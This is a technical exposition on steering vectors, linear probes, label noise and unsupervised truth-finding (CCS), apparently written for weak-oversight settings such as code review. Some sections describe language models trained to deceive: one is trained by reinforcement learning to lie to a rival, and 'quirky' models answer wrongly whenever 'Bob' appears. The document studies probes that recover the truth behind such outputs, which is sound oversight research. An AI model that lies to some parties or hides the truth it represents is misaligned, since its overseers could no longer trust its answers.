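A steering vector that works on average can fail on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. For several behaviours, the vector pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way. Some of the variation came from the layout of the questions. One vector still worked better when the wanted answer was option A, and another when it was option B, even though the training data was balanced between the two.

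The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models (rank correlation 0.77). Most vectors still worked after a change of prompt, but less well when the new prompt changed the model's usual behaviour. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't normally do.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked in the training activations for signs that steering would be unreliable, across 36 such behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the pairs' differences pointed the same way and when the two classes overlapped little along the steering direction. If half of the pairs differ along one direction and the other half differ by the same amount along a perpendicular one, the average difference has a cosine of only 0.71 with each pair's difference and may represent neither well.

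A team could run this check before using a vector. With poor labels, low agreement could mean either that the concept isn't linear or that the reviewers made many mistakes, because a pair with swapped labels also points the wrong way.

### The cost of a stronger push

Raising the steering strength $\alpha$ strengthens the wanted behaviour, but also increases the effect on any other concept whose direction isn't perpendicular to the steering vector. Wu and colleagues found that answers became steadily less relevant to the instruction as they increased the strength, whichever method they used.

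Steering also reduces a model's general ability. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), stronger steering with a vector for "evil" lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Weaker steering does much less harm. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports losses of at most 2.25 percentage points on MMLU in 11 models within a moderate range of strengths. The effect also depends on which tokens are steered. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), MMLU performance collapsed when a competing method, at its best settings, steered every token instead of only the last token of the prompt, and the model printed fragments of web addresses.

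A larger $\alpha$ can make up for a vector that label errors have shortened, but it also brings back the side effects of the original push.

### When fine-tuning damages good features

Fine-tuning, however, can do worse than a linear probe when the test data differ from the training data. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) trained image networks on correct labels and tested them on shifted data, for example training on satellite pictures of North America and testing on pictures of Africa and Europe. On new pictures of the kind used in training, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and a linear probe 82.9%. On shifted data, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and the probe 66.2%.

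A tiny network shows how this happens. It turns an input $(x_1, x_2)$ into one activation, $h = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and predicts $w h$. The right answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and pretraining has set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. $x_2$ is zero in every training example.

A probe leaves $b_1$ and $b_2$ alone and learns $w = 2$, which is right for every input. Fine-tuning starts from $w = 0$ and adjusts $w$ and $b_1$ together until $w b_1 = 2$. It never adjusts $b_2$, because $x_2$ never affects the training loss. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $b_1^2 - w^2$ at its initial value of 1, so training ends at $b_1 \approx 1.60$ and $w \approx 1.25$. The fine-tuned network predicts

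$$2x_1 + 1.25x_2,$$

which is perfect on the training data and wrong whenever $x_2$ isn't zero.

Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. For linear networks with good pretrained features and a large shift, they prove that fine-tuning does worse than a probe throughout training, so early stopping can't fix it. In their experiments, fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy on shifted data even when they used that data to decide when to stop, compared with 67.1% for the probe. But the probe had no advantage when the new data closely resembled the old or the pretrained features were poor.

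The remedy is to train a probe and then fine-tune the model, using the probe's direction as the starting point. In the tiny network, fine-tuning would start at $w = 2$, where the error is already zero, so the features would stay intact. In the experiments, this method averaged 85.7% accuracy on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data, better than either probing or fine-tuning alone.

Distortion matters when oversight is weak because people can label only the examples they understand, and the model then has to handle ones they don't. It may be milder in language models that answer in words, because their output layer is already trained, whereas Kumar and colleagues attached a new one with random weights.

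Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) provide a partial test in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They trained four language models by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and tested them on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. They either fine-tuned all the weights or froze them and trained one steering vector per layer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

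| Model | GSM8K, all weights | GSM8K, vectors | MATH, all weights | MATH, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.9 | 73.8 | 40.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 86.5 | 79.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.5 | 70.4 | 16.9 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.2 | 87.2 | 46.7 | 48.5 |

Full fine-tuning matched or beat the vectors on the familiar problems but did worse on the harder ones in three of the four models, much as in the image experiments. When the researchers trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, however, full fine-tuning beat the vectors in three of the four models. LoRA adapters did slightly better than the vectors on the harder problems in three models, so changing the weights a little did no obvious damage.

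Yang and colleagues trained each method on English and measured how much of its improvement in the overall steering score remained in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. LoRA kept 92%, full fine-tuning 68% (on only 13 concepts) and the difference of means 46%. The difference of means introduced the concept as strongly as in English, but it harmed fluency and relevance more than twice as much. So, at least for steering, leaving the weights unchanged did not guarantee better transfer between languages.

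### Which tasks suit a single direction

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) notes that researchers widely regard steering vectors as amplifiers of computations a model already performs. Amplification suits tasks such as flagging a concept or strengthening a tone or tendency, but not rules that require different behaviour at different points in an answer.

In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived directions from questions with and without an added instruction, then used them to steer three models without giving the instruction. With the best steering method for each model, 28% to 39% of answers followed the instruction, compared with 90% to 96% with prompting. Steering models to write in lower case was relatively easy, but no direction got them to end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!" Pushing constantly in one direction probably can't produce ordinary text for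 most of an answer and then one particular sentence.

The evidence is less clear for skills that take several steps. In the same study, the best directions raised accuracy on MATH problems by only 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points. But the vectors of Sinii and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K from 29% to 80%. Some of that gain may come from learning the required answer format, but the result suggests that a model can sometimes use a multi-step skill it already has without changes to its weights.

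It took much more than a single direction, though. For Llama-3.1-8B, one vector in each of the 32 layers adds up to about 131,000 trained numbers, and the training used thousands of problems with known answers, which a team with poor labels doesn't have. Sinii and colleagues assume, but did not test, that a vector can't give a model a skill it lacks. If they are right, a direction could help a model use secure coding habits it already has, but teaching it an unfamiliar procedure would require changing its weights.

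## Annotator errors that follow a pattern

Random errors average out over enough programs, but systematic ones don't. If reviewers trust confident explanations, collecting more of their labels only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

### Truth and persuasiveness

Suppose that every program comes with a written argument that it is correct. Let $T$ be $+1$ if the program really is correct and $-1$ if it isn't, and let $S$ be $+1$ if the argument is persuasive and $-1$ if it isn't. $T$ and $S$ are independent, so faulty programs come with persuasive arguments as often as correct ones do. The model's activation is

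$$h = T\,a + S\,b + \text{a little noise},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular directions. The longer $b$ is compared with $a$, the more salient persuasiveness is.

Annotators always give the right label when $T$ and $S$ agree. They are right 60% of the time when $T$ and $S$ conflict, such as when a faulty program comes with a persuasive argument. $T$ and $S$ conflict on half of the items, so annotators are right 80% of the time overall.

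Write $y = \pm 1$ for the label. The two labels are equally common, so the difference of means is $2\,\mathbb{E}[y\,h]$, which depends on how well the label matches $T$ and $S$. It matches $T$ on 80% of items, so $\mathbb{E}[yT] = 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. It matches $S$ on all the agreeing items and on the 40% of conflicting items that annotators get wrong. That makes 70% of items, so $\mathbb{E}[yS] = 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The difference of means is therefore proportional to

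$$0.6\,a + 0.4\,b.$$

If the same number of errors were random, $\mathbb{E}[yS]$ would be zero and the direction would be exactly $a$.

Ignoring the noise, the probe gives an item a score proportional to

$$0.6\,|a|^2\,T + 0.4\,|b|^2\,S.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equally long, this score always has the same sign as $T$, so the probe is right on every item and more accurate than the annotators whose labels trained it. If $b$ is twice as long as $a$, the score becomes $0.6\,T + 1.6\,S$ and has the sign of $S$. The probe then gets every conflicting item wrong and scores 50%, much worse than its annotators. The sign switches from that of $T$ to that of $S$ on conflicting items when $b$ is about 1.22 times as long as $a$.

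Steering with this vector has an unwanted side effect even when the probe is perfect. When $a$ and $b$ are equally long, pushing the model towards correct programs also pushes it two thirds as far towards persuasive arguments. Anderson and colleagues found a similar effect when they mixed another behaviour's data into a steering set.

### Learners that don't depend on salience

A least-squares probe avoids the problem of salience because it divides out how much the activations vary in each direction. The variance is $|a|^2$ along $a$ and $|b|^2$ along $b$, which cancels the squared lengths in the score and leaves

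$$0.6\,T + 0.4\,S.$$

This has the same sign as $T$, whatever the length of $b$. The variances don't depend on the labels, so a team can estimate them from unlabelled programs.

The cancellation is exact only without noise and without a penalty on large weights. A penalty of $\lambda$ on the squared weights changes the score to

$$0.6\,\frac{|a|^2}{|a|^2+\lambda}\,T + 0.4\,\frac{|b|^2}{|b|^2+\lambda}\,S.$$

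If $a$ has length 1 and $b$ has length 2, the probe follows persuasiveness again once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.8. A strong penalty protects a logistic probe against random flips by turning it into a difference of means, but it also makes the probe sensitive to salience. A team that expects both kinds of error can't simply choose the largest penalty.

A flexible classifier that doesn't memorise individual labels also recovers the truth here. It learns the most common label for each of the four combinations of $T$ and $S$, which is correct in all four. Fine-tuning that stops before the model memorises errors should do nearly as well.

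If annotators are right on only 40% of the conflicting items, the least-squares score becomes $0.4\,T + 0.6\,S$, and the most common label on those items is wrong. The least-squares probe and the flexible classifier then get every conflicting item wrong, and so does the difference of means if $a$ and $b$ are equally long. All three have an overall accuracy of 50%, compared with 70% for the annotators.

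| Annotators right on conflicting items | Length of $b$ relative to $a$ | Annotators overall | Difference of means | Least squares or flexible classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 2 | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 40% | 1 | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 70% | 100% | 50% |

Fitting only an average helps only in the last row. If persuasiveness is faint enough, the difference of means recovers the truth even though most labels on the conflicting items are wrong. But a salient misleading feature can make it fail even when most of those labels are right. The difference of means therefore depends on both the feature's salience and whether most annotators judge the conflicting items correctly, while the other two learners depend only on the majority.

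### Why overall accuracy is a poor guide

The annotators' overall accuracy doesn't show whether most of their labels are right on the items that conflict. Suppose they are still right 80% of the time, but only a quarter of the items conflict. If all the errors fall on those items, the annotators get 80% of them wrong. A flexible classifier then learns the majority label, gets all of them wrong and scores 75%, slightly below its annotators.

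Asking more annotators helps only if most of them are right. If 15 annotators judge independently and each is right on 60% of conflicting items, their majority vote is right on 79%. The difference of means then works if $b$ is less than 1.9 times the length of $a$. If each annotator is right on only 40%, the majority vote is right on 21%, so voting adds errors to items where most labels were already wrong.

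Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) show in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that when errors are uniform, the best possible classifier tolerates them until the correct label is no longer the most common one. This happens at 50% wrong labels for two classes and 90% for ten. When errors depend on the features, the correct label has to be the most common one within each kind of example, so a few errors overall can do serious damage if they are concentrated in one kind.

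The researchers tested this with a small neural network and artificial data in up to ten clusters. The most harmful errors gave clear-cut examples the label of the next most likely class. These errors lowered accuracy considerably even when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. Errors on borderline examples did less harm, presumably because a classifier is unsure about those anyway. Methods designed to cope with wrong labels also lost accuracy when the errors depended on the features. These results suggest that a team should worry more about reviewers confidently approving plainly faulty code than about honest disagreement over borderline code.

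### Correct labels without conflicting cases

A team might try to avoid the annotators' mistakes by keeping only the items that annotators reliably label correctly. In the worked example, these are the items on which $T$ and $S$ agree. All the labels are then correct, but every activation is $T(a+b)$. On an item where $T$ and $S$ disagree, the feature that a difference of means follows therefore depends only on salience, as in the earlier calculation about reviewers' beliefs.

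In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) produced this situation in a language model. The model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, so the expected answer always matches the true bit with allies and never does with rivals. Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it answered falsely in every rival test, then trained logistic probes to read the true bit from its activations.

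At the final layer, probes trained only on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations. They ranked the bits almost perfectly backwards because they tracked the answer the model was about to give. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation, again with correct labels, had an AUROC of 1.000. The true bit was therefore still readable from the activations, and the first probes failed because their training data had no examples where the true bit and the model's answer differed.

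The second set of probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conflicts. The task was unusually easy, since the prompt stated the bit and the probe may only have read a stored copy. In every model whose probes ranked the bits backwards, including this one, probes trained only on allies reached 1.000 at earlier layers.

Ordinary validation wouldn't have caught the mistake. In a version with Llama-3.1-8B, which lied because it was instructed to, Jayabahu compared two probes that both classified every held-out ally example correctly. On the same rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. A team that tests a code probe only on programs its reviewers understand could make the same mistake.

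### Models that give wrong answers for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues ran a broader test of whether probes can find the truth when a model's output is systematically false. They wrote 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and fine-tuned eight models on each set, producing 96 "quirky" models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make errors that follow a rule when "Bob" appears. When checking addition, for example, Bob accepts a result whose first digit is one too high. When he judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he only checks for words such as "not" and "never".

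The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. They scored the probes with a version of the PGR based on AUROC, where 0 is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers and 1 is the score of a probe trained and tested on Alice's questions with correct labels. The best method, a logistic probe on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. It still recovered 75% when trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest.

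| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, on contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Difference of means, on contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Logistic, on single prompts | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Difference of means, on single prompts | 0.76 | 0.69 |

These probes were trained on correct labels, so the results show that a probe can find the truth when the model's outputs are false, but not that it can do so when the annotators' labels are false. Probes on middle layers usually still tracked the truth on Bob's questions, but those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output, as Jayabahu's did.

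The reference points for the PGR come closer to a test of wrong labels. For the lower one, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Bob's questions with Bob's answers as labels. Its average AUROC against the truth on hard questions was 0.53, hardly better than guessing. A logistic probe trained on the same kind of activations with correct labels reached 0.86, so the activations did contain information about the truth, but the wrong labels trained the first probe to track something else.

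The worked example predicts this result. Where Bob's rule and the truth conflict, every one of his labels is wrong. His rule is probably also very salient, because the researchers had trained the model to answer by it and took the activations from the final layer. On multiplication, the probe trained on Bob's answers had an AUROC of 0.21, so it usually ranked false results above true ones. Probes trained on Bob's answers also failed to pick out the truth on Alice's questions, although the model answers those correctly.

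Some of Bob's rules did much less damage. When asked whether a city is the capital of its region, Bob says yes if it is the region's largest city. A probe trained on these answers still had an AUROC of 0.89 on hard questions, compared with 0.93 for one trained on correct labels. Mallen and colleagues report that the models found this rule difficult to learn. The probe may also have done well because the largest city is often the capital, so Bob's labels were often right.

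### Truth and popular misconceptions

People's misconceptions are less artificial than Bob's rules. If a model represents what people believe separately from what is true, a probe trained on good labels should be able to identify what is true where the two differ. Evidence suggests that large models do represent them separately, at least for beliefs that people have since given up.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied Meta's Llama-3.3-70B using statements chosen for 15 historical characters. Some were false but widely believed in the character's time, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. Others were false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. The researchers trained a logistic truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from an existing dataset, then applied it to the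 historical statements.

| Statement | Average truth-probe score |
|---|---|
| True, and accepted at the time | +0.41 |
| False, but believed at the time | −1.10 |
| False, and rejected at the time | −0.97 |

The probe did not score the old misconceptions as truer than other falsehoods for having been popular. The model did represent the difference, though. A second probe distinguished the misconceptions from the other falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy, and the cosine between its direction and the truth direction was −0.003, so the two were nearly perpendicular. This resembles the geometry of the worked example. Because another language model wrote the two kinds of falsehood from different instructions, the second probe may have partly picked up differences in wording.

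The truth probe had an easier task than a probe trained on weak supervisors' labels would have. Its labels were correct, and modern texts mostly describe the aether as a mistake. A misconception that most authors and annotators still share would appear in the training text as fact, and the model might represent it as true.

Zou and colleagues' truth directions did well on *TruthfulQA* (2021), but this result has a similar limit, because people answered 94% of the benchmark's questions truthfully. Neither study tested the case that matters most for weak oversight, which is training a probe on labels from people who held the misconception.

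Other work suggests that truth probes may measure more than truth, even with correct labels. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) warns that they may pick up anything correlated with truth in their training data, including common beliefs. According to *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, earlier studies often trained and tested probes on the same or similar datasets, so the probes may have fitted peculiarities of those datasets. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 models and found that common probing methods didn't give a reliable direction that carried over to new data, and in some settings did worse than asking the model.

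A single direction may not capture truth completely either. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) trained a probe on true and false answers to the TruthfulQA questions, then trained a second probe perpendicular to the first. The second probe also did better than guessing. The model may represent truth along several directions, or the second probe may have found something that only correlates with true answers.

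Fine-tuning also carries the risk that consistently bad data will change how the model represents truth. Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on bad medical advice and trained a new truth probe on the fine-tuned model. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, scores for false statements that denied or defended historical atrocities rose by 0.28, even though the training data was about medicine. Scores for ordinary factual errors rose by only 0.01. The new truth direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the old one.

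Fine-tuning doesn't always have such a large effect. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer in the style of a historical character, that character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05.

### Which errors a student inherits

Bob's rule about capital cities did little harm, and his arithmetic rules did a great deal. A possible reason is that a model trained on weak labels, often called the student, can only inherit errors that it can represent. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for students that are linear in their labels, such as a least-squares probe on fixed activations. Let $f$ be the true answer, $e$ the supervisor's error, and $P$ the operation that keeps only the part of a function that the student can express. With unlimited data, the student's mean squared error is

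$$\lVert f - Pf\rVert^2 + \lVert Pe\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The second is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can express, all of which the student inherits.

In the worked example with annotators who are right on 60% of conflicting items, the labels have a mean squared error of 0.8. The least-squares probe averages out 0.48 of this, which is random given $T$ and $S$. It reproduces the other 0.32, which depends on persuasiveness. The probe still classifies every item correctly because the reproduced error is too small to change the sign of any score. When annotators are right on only 40% of conflicting items, this error is large enough to change the sign of some scores, so the probe misclassifies those items.

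A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value as a teacher. In an example from Li and Cai, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In a simulation with structured errors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction. All their experiments use synthetic data, and the theory covers fine-tuning only as a linear approximation.

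The formula implies that a probe on a stronger model can reproduce labeling errors that a probe on a weaker model would have filtered out. This is because a stronger model represents more features along simple directions, probably including many of the features that mislead people.

### A test with misleading backgrounds

Image models allow a more realistic test. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, used four datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the right answer. In one, waterbirds appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land in all but 5% of the training images. Both the weak supervisor and the strong student were frozen image networks with a trained classifier on top, so the student was a probe trained on weak labels.

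The student outperformed the supervisor when 5% of the supervisor's training images, and 5% of the new images it labelled for the student, showed a bird against the wrong background. Raising the share in the new images to half reduced the student's advantage rather than increasing it, and the same happened on the other three datasets. The supervisor had learned to rely partly on the background, so the more balanced images presumably gave the student more labels that were wrong in the same way. Balanced images did help when the supervisor had also learned from balanced data.

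Liu and colleagues' theory leads to the same conclusion. Given enough images, the student always beats its supervisor if the pattern breaks equally often in both sets of data, but it may not if the rates differ, even with unlimited images. A code-review team would therefore benefit from adding more tricky programs only if its reviewers can judge them.

The researchers also propose a remedy that needs no trusted labels. After the first round of training, they keep the images on which the student is most confident and retrain it on those. They also replace the usual loss, $-\log p$, with

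$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the supervisor's label and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. This loss puts less pressure on the student to accept labels it finds implausible. At $p = 0.01$ the usual loss is 4.6, while the new one is 1.8 for $q = 0.5$.

The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative gains of 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. When the supervisor was biased and the new images were balanced, part of the gain seems to have come from discarding images that broke the pattern. Discarding them removes many wrong labels, but also the conflicting cases that could teach the student to ignore the background.

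### What unlabelled data can't reveal

Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabelled data is enough, in general, to predict whether annotators' errors will pass to the student. In a simplified version of their example, $u$, $z$ and $v$ are independent, and each equals $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The student can express $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The supervisor labels every item with $2u + z + v$.

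If the true answer is $\tfrac12 u + v$, the supervisor's mean squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so training the student increases the error. If the true answer is $-\tfrac12 u - v$, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so training reduces it. The inputs, the supervisor's labels and the trained student are identical in both cases, so only labels known to be correct can distinguish them.

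Comparing several annotators doesn't solve the problem, because their disagreements reveal how their errors differ and not the error they have in common. A few correct labels do help a team decide how much weight to give each annotator. With $m$ annotators and $n$ correct labels of $+1$ or $-1$, Li and Cai's bound on the expected extra squared error, compared with the best possible weighting, is

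$$\frac{m-1}{n}.$$

For five annotators and 200 correct labels, this is 0.02, and it doesn't grow with the number of dimensions in the activations. But if all five annotators make the same mistake, even the best possible weighting reproduces it.

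## Finding a truth direction with no labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses no labels, so annotators' random or systematic errors can't affect the direction it finds. But it can find the direction of another feature instead of truth if that feature shows more strongly in the activations.

### How CCS works

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
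2. Run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.
4. Use a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the text is true. Call it $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text.
5. Adjust the probe's weights by gradient descent to minimise the average over all pairs of

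$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss. Without it, a probe could reach zero loss by giving every text a probability of 0.5.

Suppose each activation has two entries, one for the last word and one for truth. The average "Yes" activation below is $(3, 0)$ and the average "No" activation is $(-3, 0)$.

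| Text | Activation | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | $(3, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| Are cats mammals? No | $(-3, -1)$ | $(0, -1)$ |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | $(3, -1)$ | $(0, -1)$ |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | $(-3, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |

A probe with weights $(0, 2)$ gives the cat pair $p^+ = \sigma(2) = 0.88$ and $p^- = \sigma(-2) = 0.12$. The consistency loss is zero and the confidence loss is $0.12^2$, or about 0.014. A probe that gave both texts 0.5 would have a total loss of 0.25, and one that gave them 0.9 and 0.8 would have a total loss of $0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13$.

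Without the subtraction in step 3, the weights $(2, 0)$ would give an even lower loss. They assign every "Yes" text a probability of 0.998 and every "No" text 0.002, so the loss is almost zero, but the probe answers "yes" to every question. Subtracting the averages sets the first entry to zero and removes this solution.

The subtraction works best when "yes" is the right answer to half of the questions. Burns, Ye and colleagues balanced their data accordingly, but a team without labels may not be able to. If 90% of programs are safe and the question is "Is this program safe?", the truth entry averages $0.8$ over the "Yes" texts and $-0.8$ over the "No" texts. After subtraction, the "Yes" and "No" entries are $-1.8$ and $1.8$ for an unsafe program but only $0.2$ and $-0.2$ for a safe one, so a little noise is enough to misclassify a safe program.

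### A direction without a sign

Reversing the weights to $(0, -2)$ gives the cat pair $p^+ = 0.12$ and $p^- = 0.88$. The loss stays the same, but every answer flips. CCS therefore sorts the questions into two groups without showing which group is "yes". Burns, Ye and colleagues scored both versions on the test set and kept the better one. This requires labels, although a few would be enough. They also describe a way to identify the groups without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them must be false, so the statement that both are true is false. The group containing that combined statement is the false one, provided the model can evaluate combined statements.

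To answer a question, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ and answers "yes" if the average is above one half. This happens exactly when $p^+$ is larger than $p^-$, so the answer depends only on the difference between the two activations. A simpler method finds the direction along which these differences vary most, their first principal component, and answers each question by which side of zero its difference falls on along that direction. As with ProFS, the method for making GPT-2 less toxic, swapping the two texts in a pair doesn't change the direction found, so nobody has to know which text is true.

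### The original results

Burns, Ye and colleagues tested CCS on six language models from 2019 to 2021 and ten datasets, including film reviews, topic classification, story endings and common-sense questions. They compared it with asking the model directly, with the threshold set so that half of the model's answers fell on each side. They used a logistic probe trained on correct labels as the ceiling. The table leaves out one model, T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

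| Model | Asking the model | CCS | First principal component | Probe with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

CCS was four points more accurate on average than asking the model, but nearly two thirds of that lead came from T5. The probe trained on correct labels was 12.5 points more accurate than CCS, so the activations contained much information that CCS didn't find. CCS's directions also carried over between tasks, which is the best evidence that it finds something general. A direction found on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, as good as directions found on those datasets.

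The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with absurd answers to unrelated questions, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so UnifiedQA's drop may come from the unfamiliar format rather than from the model giving answers that it internally represents as false. CCS kept its accuracy only on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that reads the prompt. On activations from the part that writes the answer, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

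### Many properties are consistent

That truth is consistent under negation doesn't mean that a consistent direction represents truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible CCS loss. Let $h$ be 1 if a question has more than ten words and 0 if it doesn't, and take a probe that sets $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Its loss on every pair is

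$$\big(h - (1 - (1 - h))\big)^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0.$$

The probe answers "yes" to long questions and "no" to short ones. The proof doesn't depend on length, so any other property could take its place.

A second theorem shows that a probe's answers can be changed to any others without changing the loss. Each answer that needs to change is flipped by replacing $p^+$ with $1 - p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1 - p^-$. For example, a pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 becomes one with 0.1 and 0.8, which turns "yes" into "no". The consistency loss is 0.01 before and after. The confidence loss is also 0.01 both times, if it is defined as the square of the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$. Farquhar and colleagues use this definition because the original version rewards only probabilities near 0.

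These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. However, a CCS probe trained on 1,000 pairs in 4,096 dimensions can generally produce any pattern of answers except all "yes" or all "no", with a loss arbitrarily close to zero, just as a logistic probe with fewer examples than dimensions can fit wrong labels. A low training loss is therefore no evidence that the probe has found truth. Whether it has depends on which of the many low-loss solutions training reaches.

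### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested what the search finds in practice by adding distractions to the text. They gave Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, contrast pairs that called each film review positive or negative. They ended a random half of the prompts with "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". Every unlabelled method then fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. The first principal component and k-means, which sorts the pair differences into two clusters, mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. So did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, and some did so with 100% accuracy. A probe trained on correct labels still classified the reviews well.

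*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how CCS can pick up a word that both texts of a pair share. A direction for "Banana" alone would give both texts the same probability, which is inconsistent, but a model may also represent combinations of features along their own directions. Suppose one entry of the activation is $+2$ for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and $-2$ for the other two combinations. The two texts of a pair then have opposite values, as CCS requires. Subtracting the averages doesn't remove this entry, because it averages zero over the "positive" texts and over the "negative" texts. If the entry for truth is $\pm 1$, the pair differences are $\pm 4$ for the combination and only $\pm 2$ for truth, so the first principal component of the differences separates the pairs by word instead of by truth.

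Truth is the same kind of combination, because whether "positive" is true depends on the review. There is therefore no formal reason for CCS to select truth in particular.

Real datasets rarely contain anything as blatant as "Banana", but they could plausibly contain stated opinions. In the experiment where the unlabelled methods recovered a fictional character's view of the review, one sentence giving Alice's opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and in a version of T5 with 11 billion weights. A version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions was less affected, and the researchers had Alice repeat her opinion to get a similarly clear result.

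In a subtler test, the prompt showed Alice choosing topics for other texts but didn't give her opinion on the one being classified. She chose the right topic except when it was a company, where she answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while classifying other topics well. The first principal component and k-means still gave the right answer.

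The wording of the prompt affects probe accuracy even without a distraction. On TruthfulQA, probes trained on Chinchilla without labels were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to read questions literally and avoid common myths. A team without labels could not measure which wording worked better.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and the first principal component agree more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. They take this as a sign that the consistency requirement does little. Laurito and colleagues point out that the two methods reward much the same thing. If $X$ and $Y$ are the scores of the two texts, both averaging zero, the variance of their difference is

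$$\mathbb{E}[X^2] + \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[XY].$$

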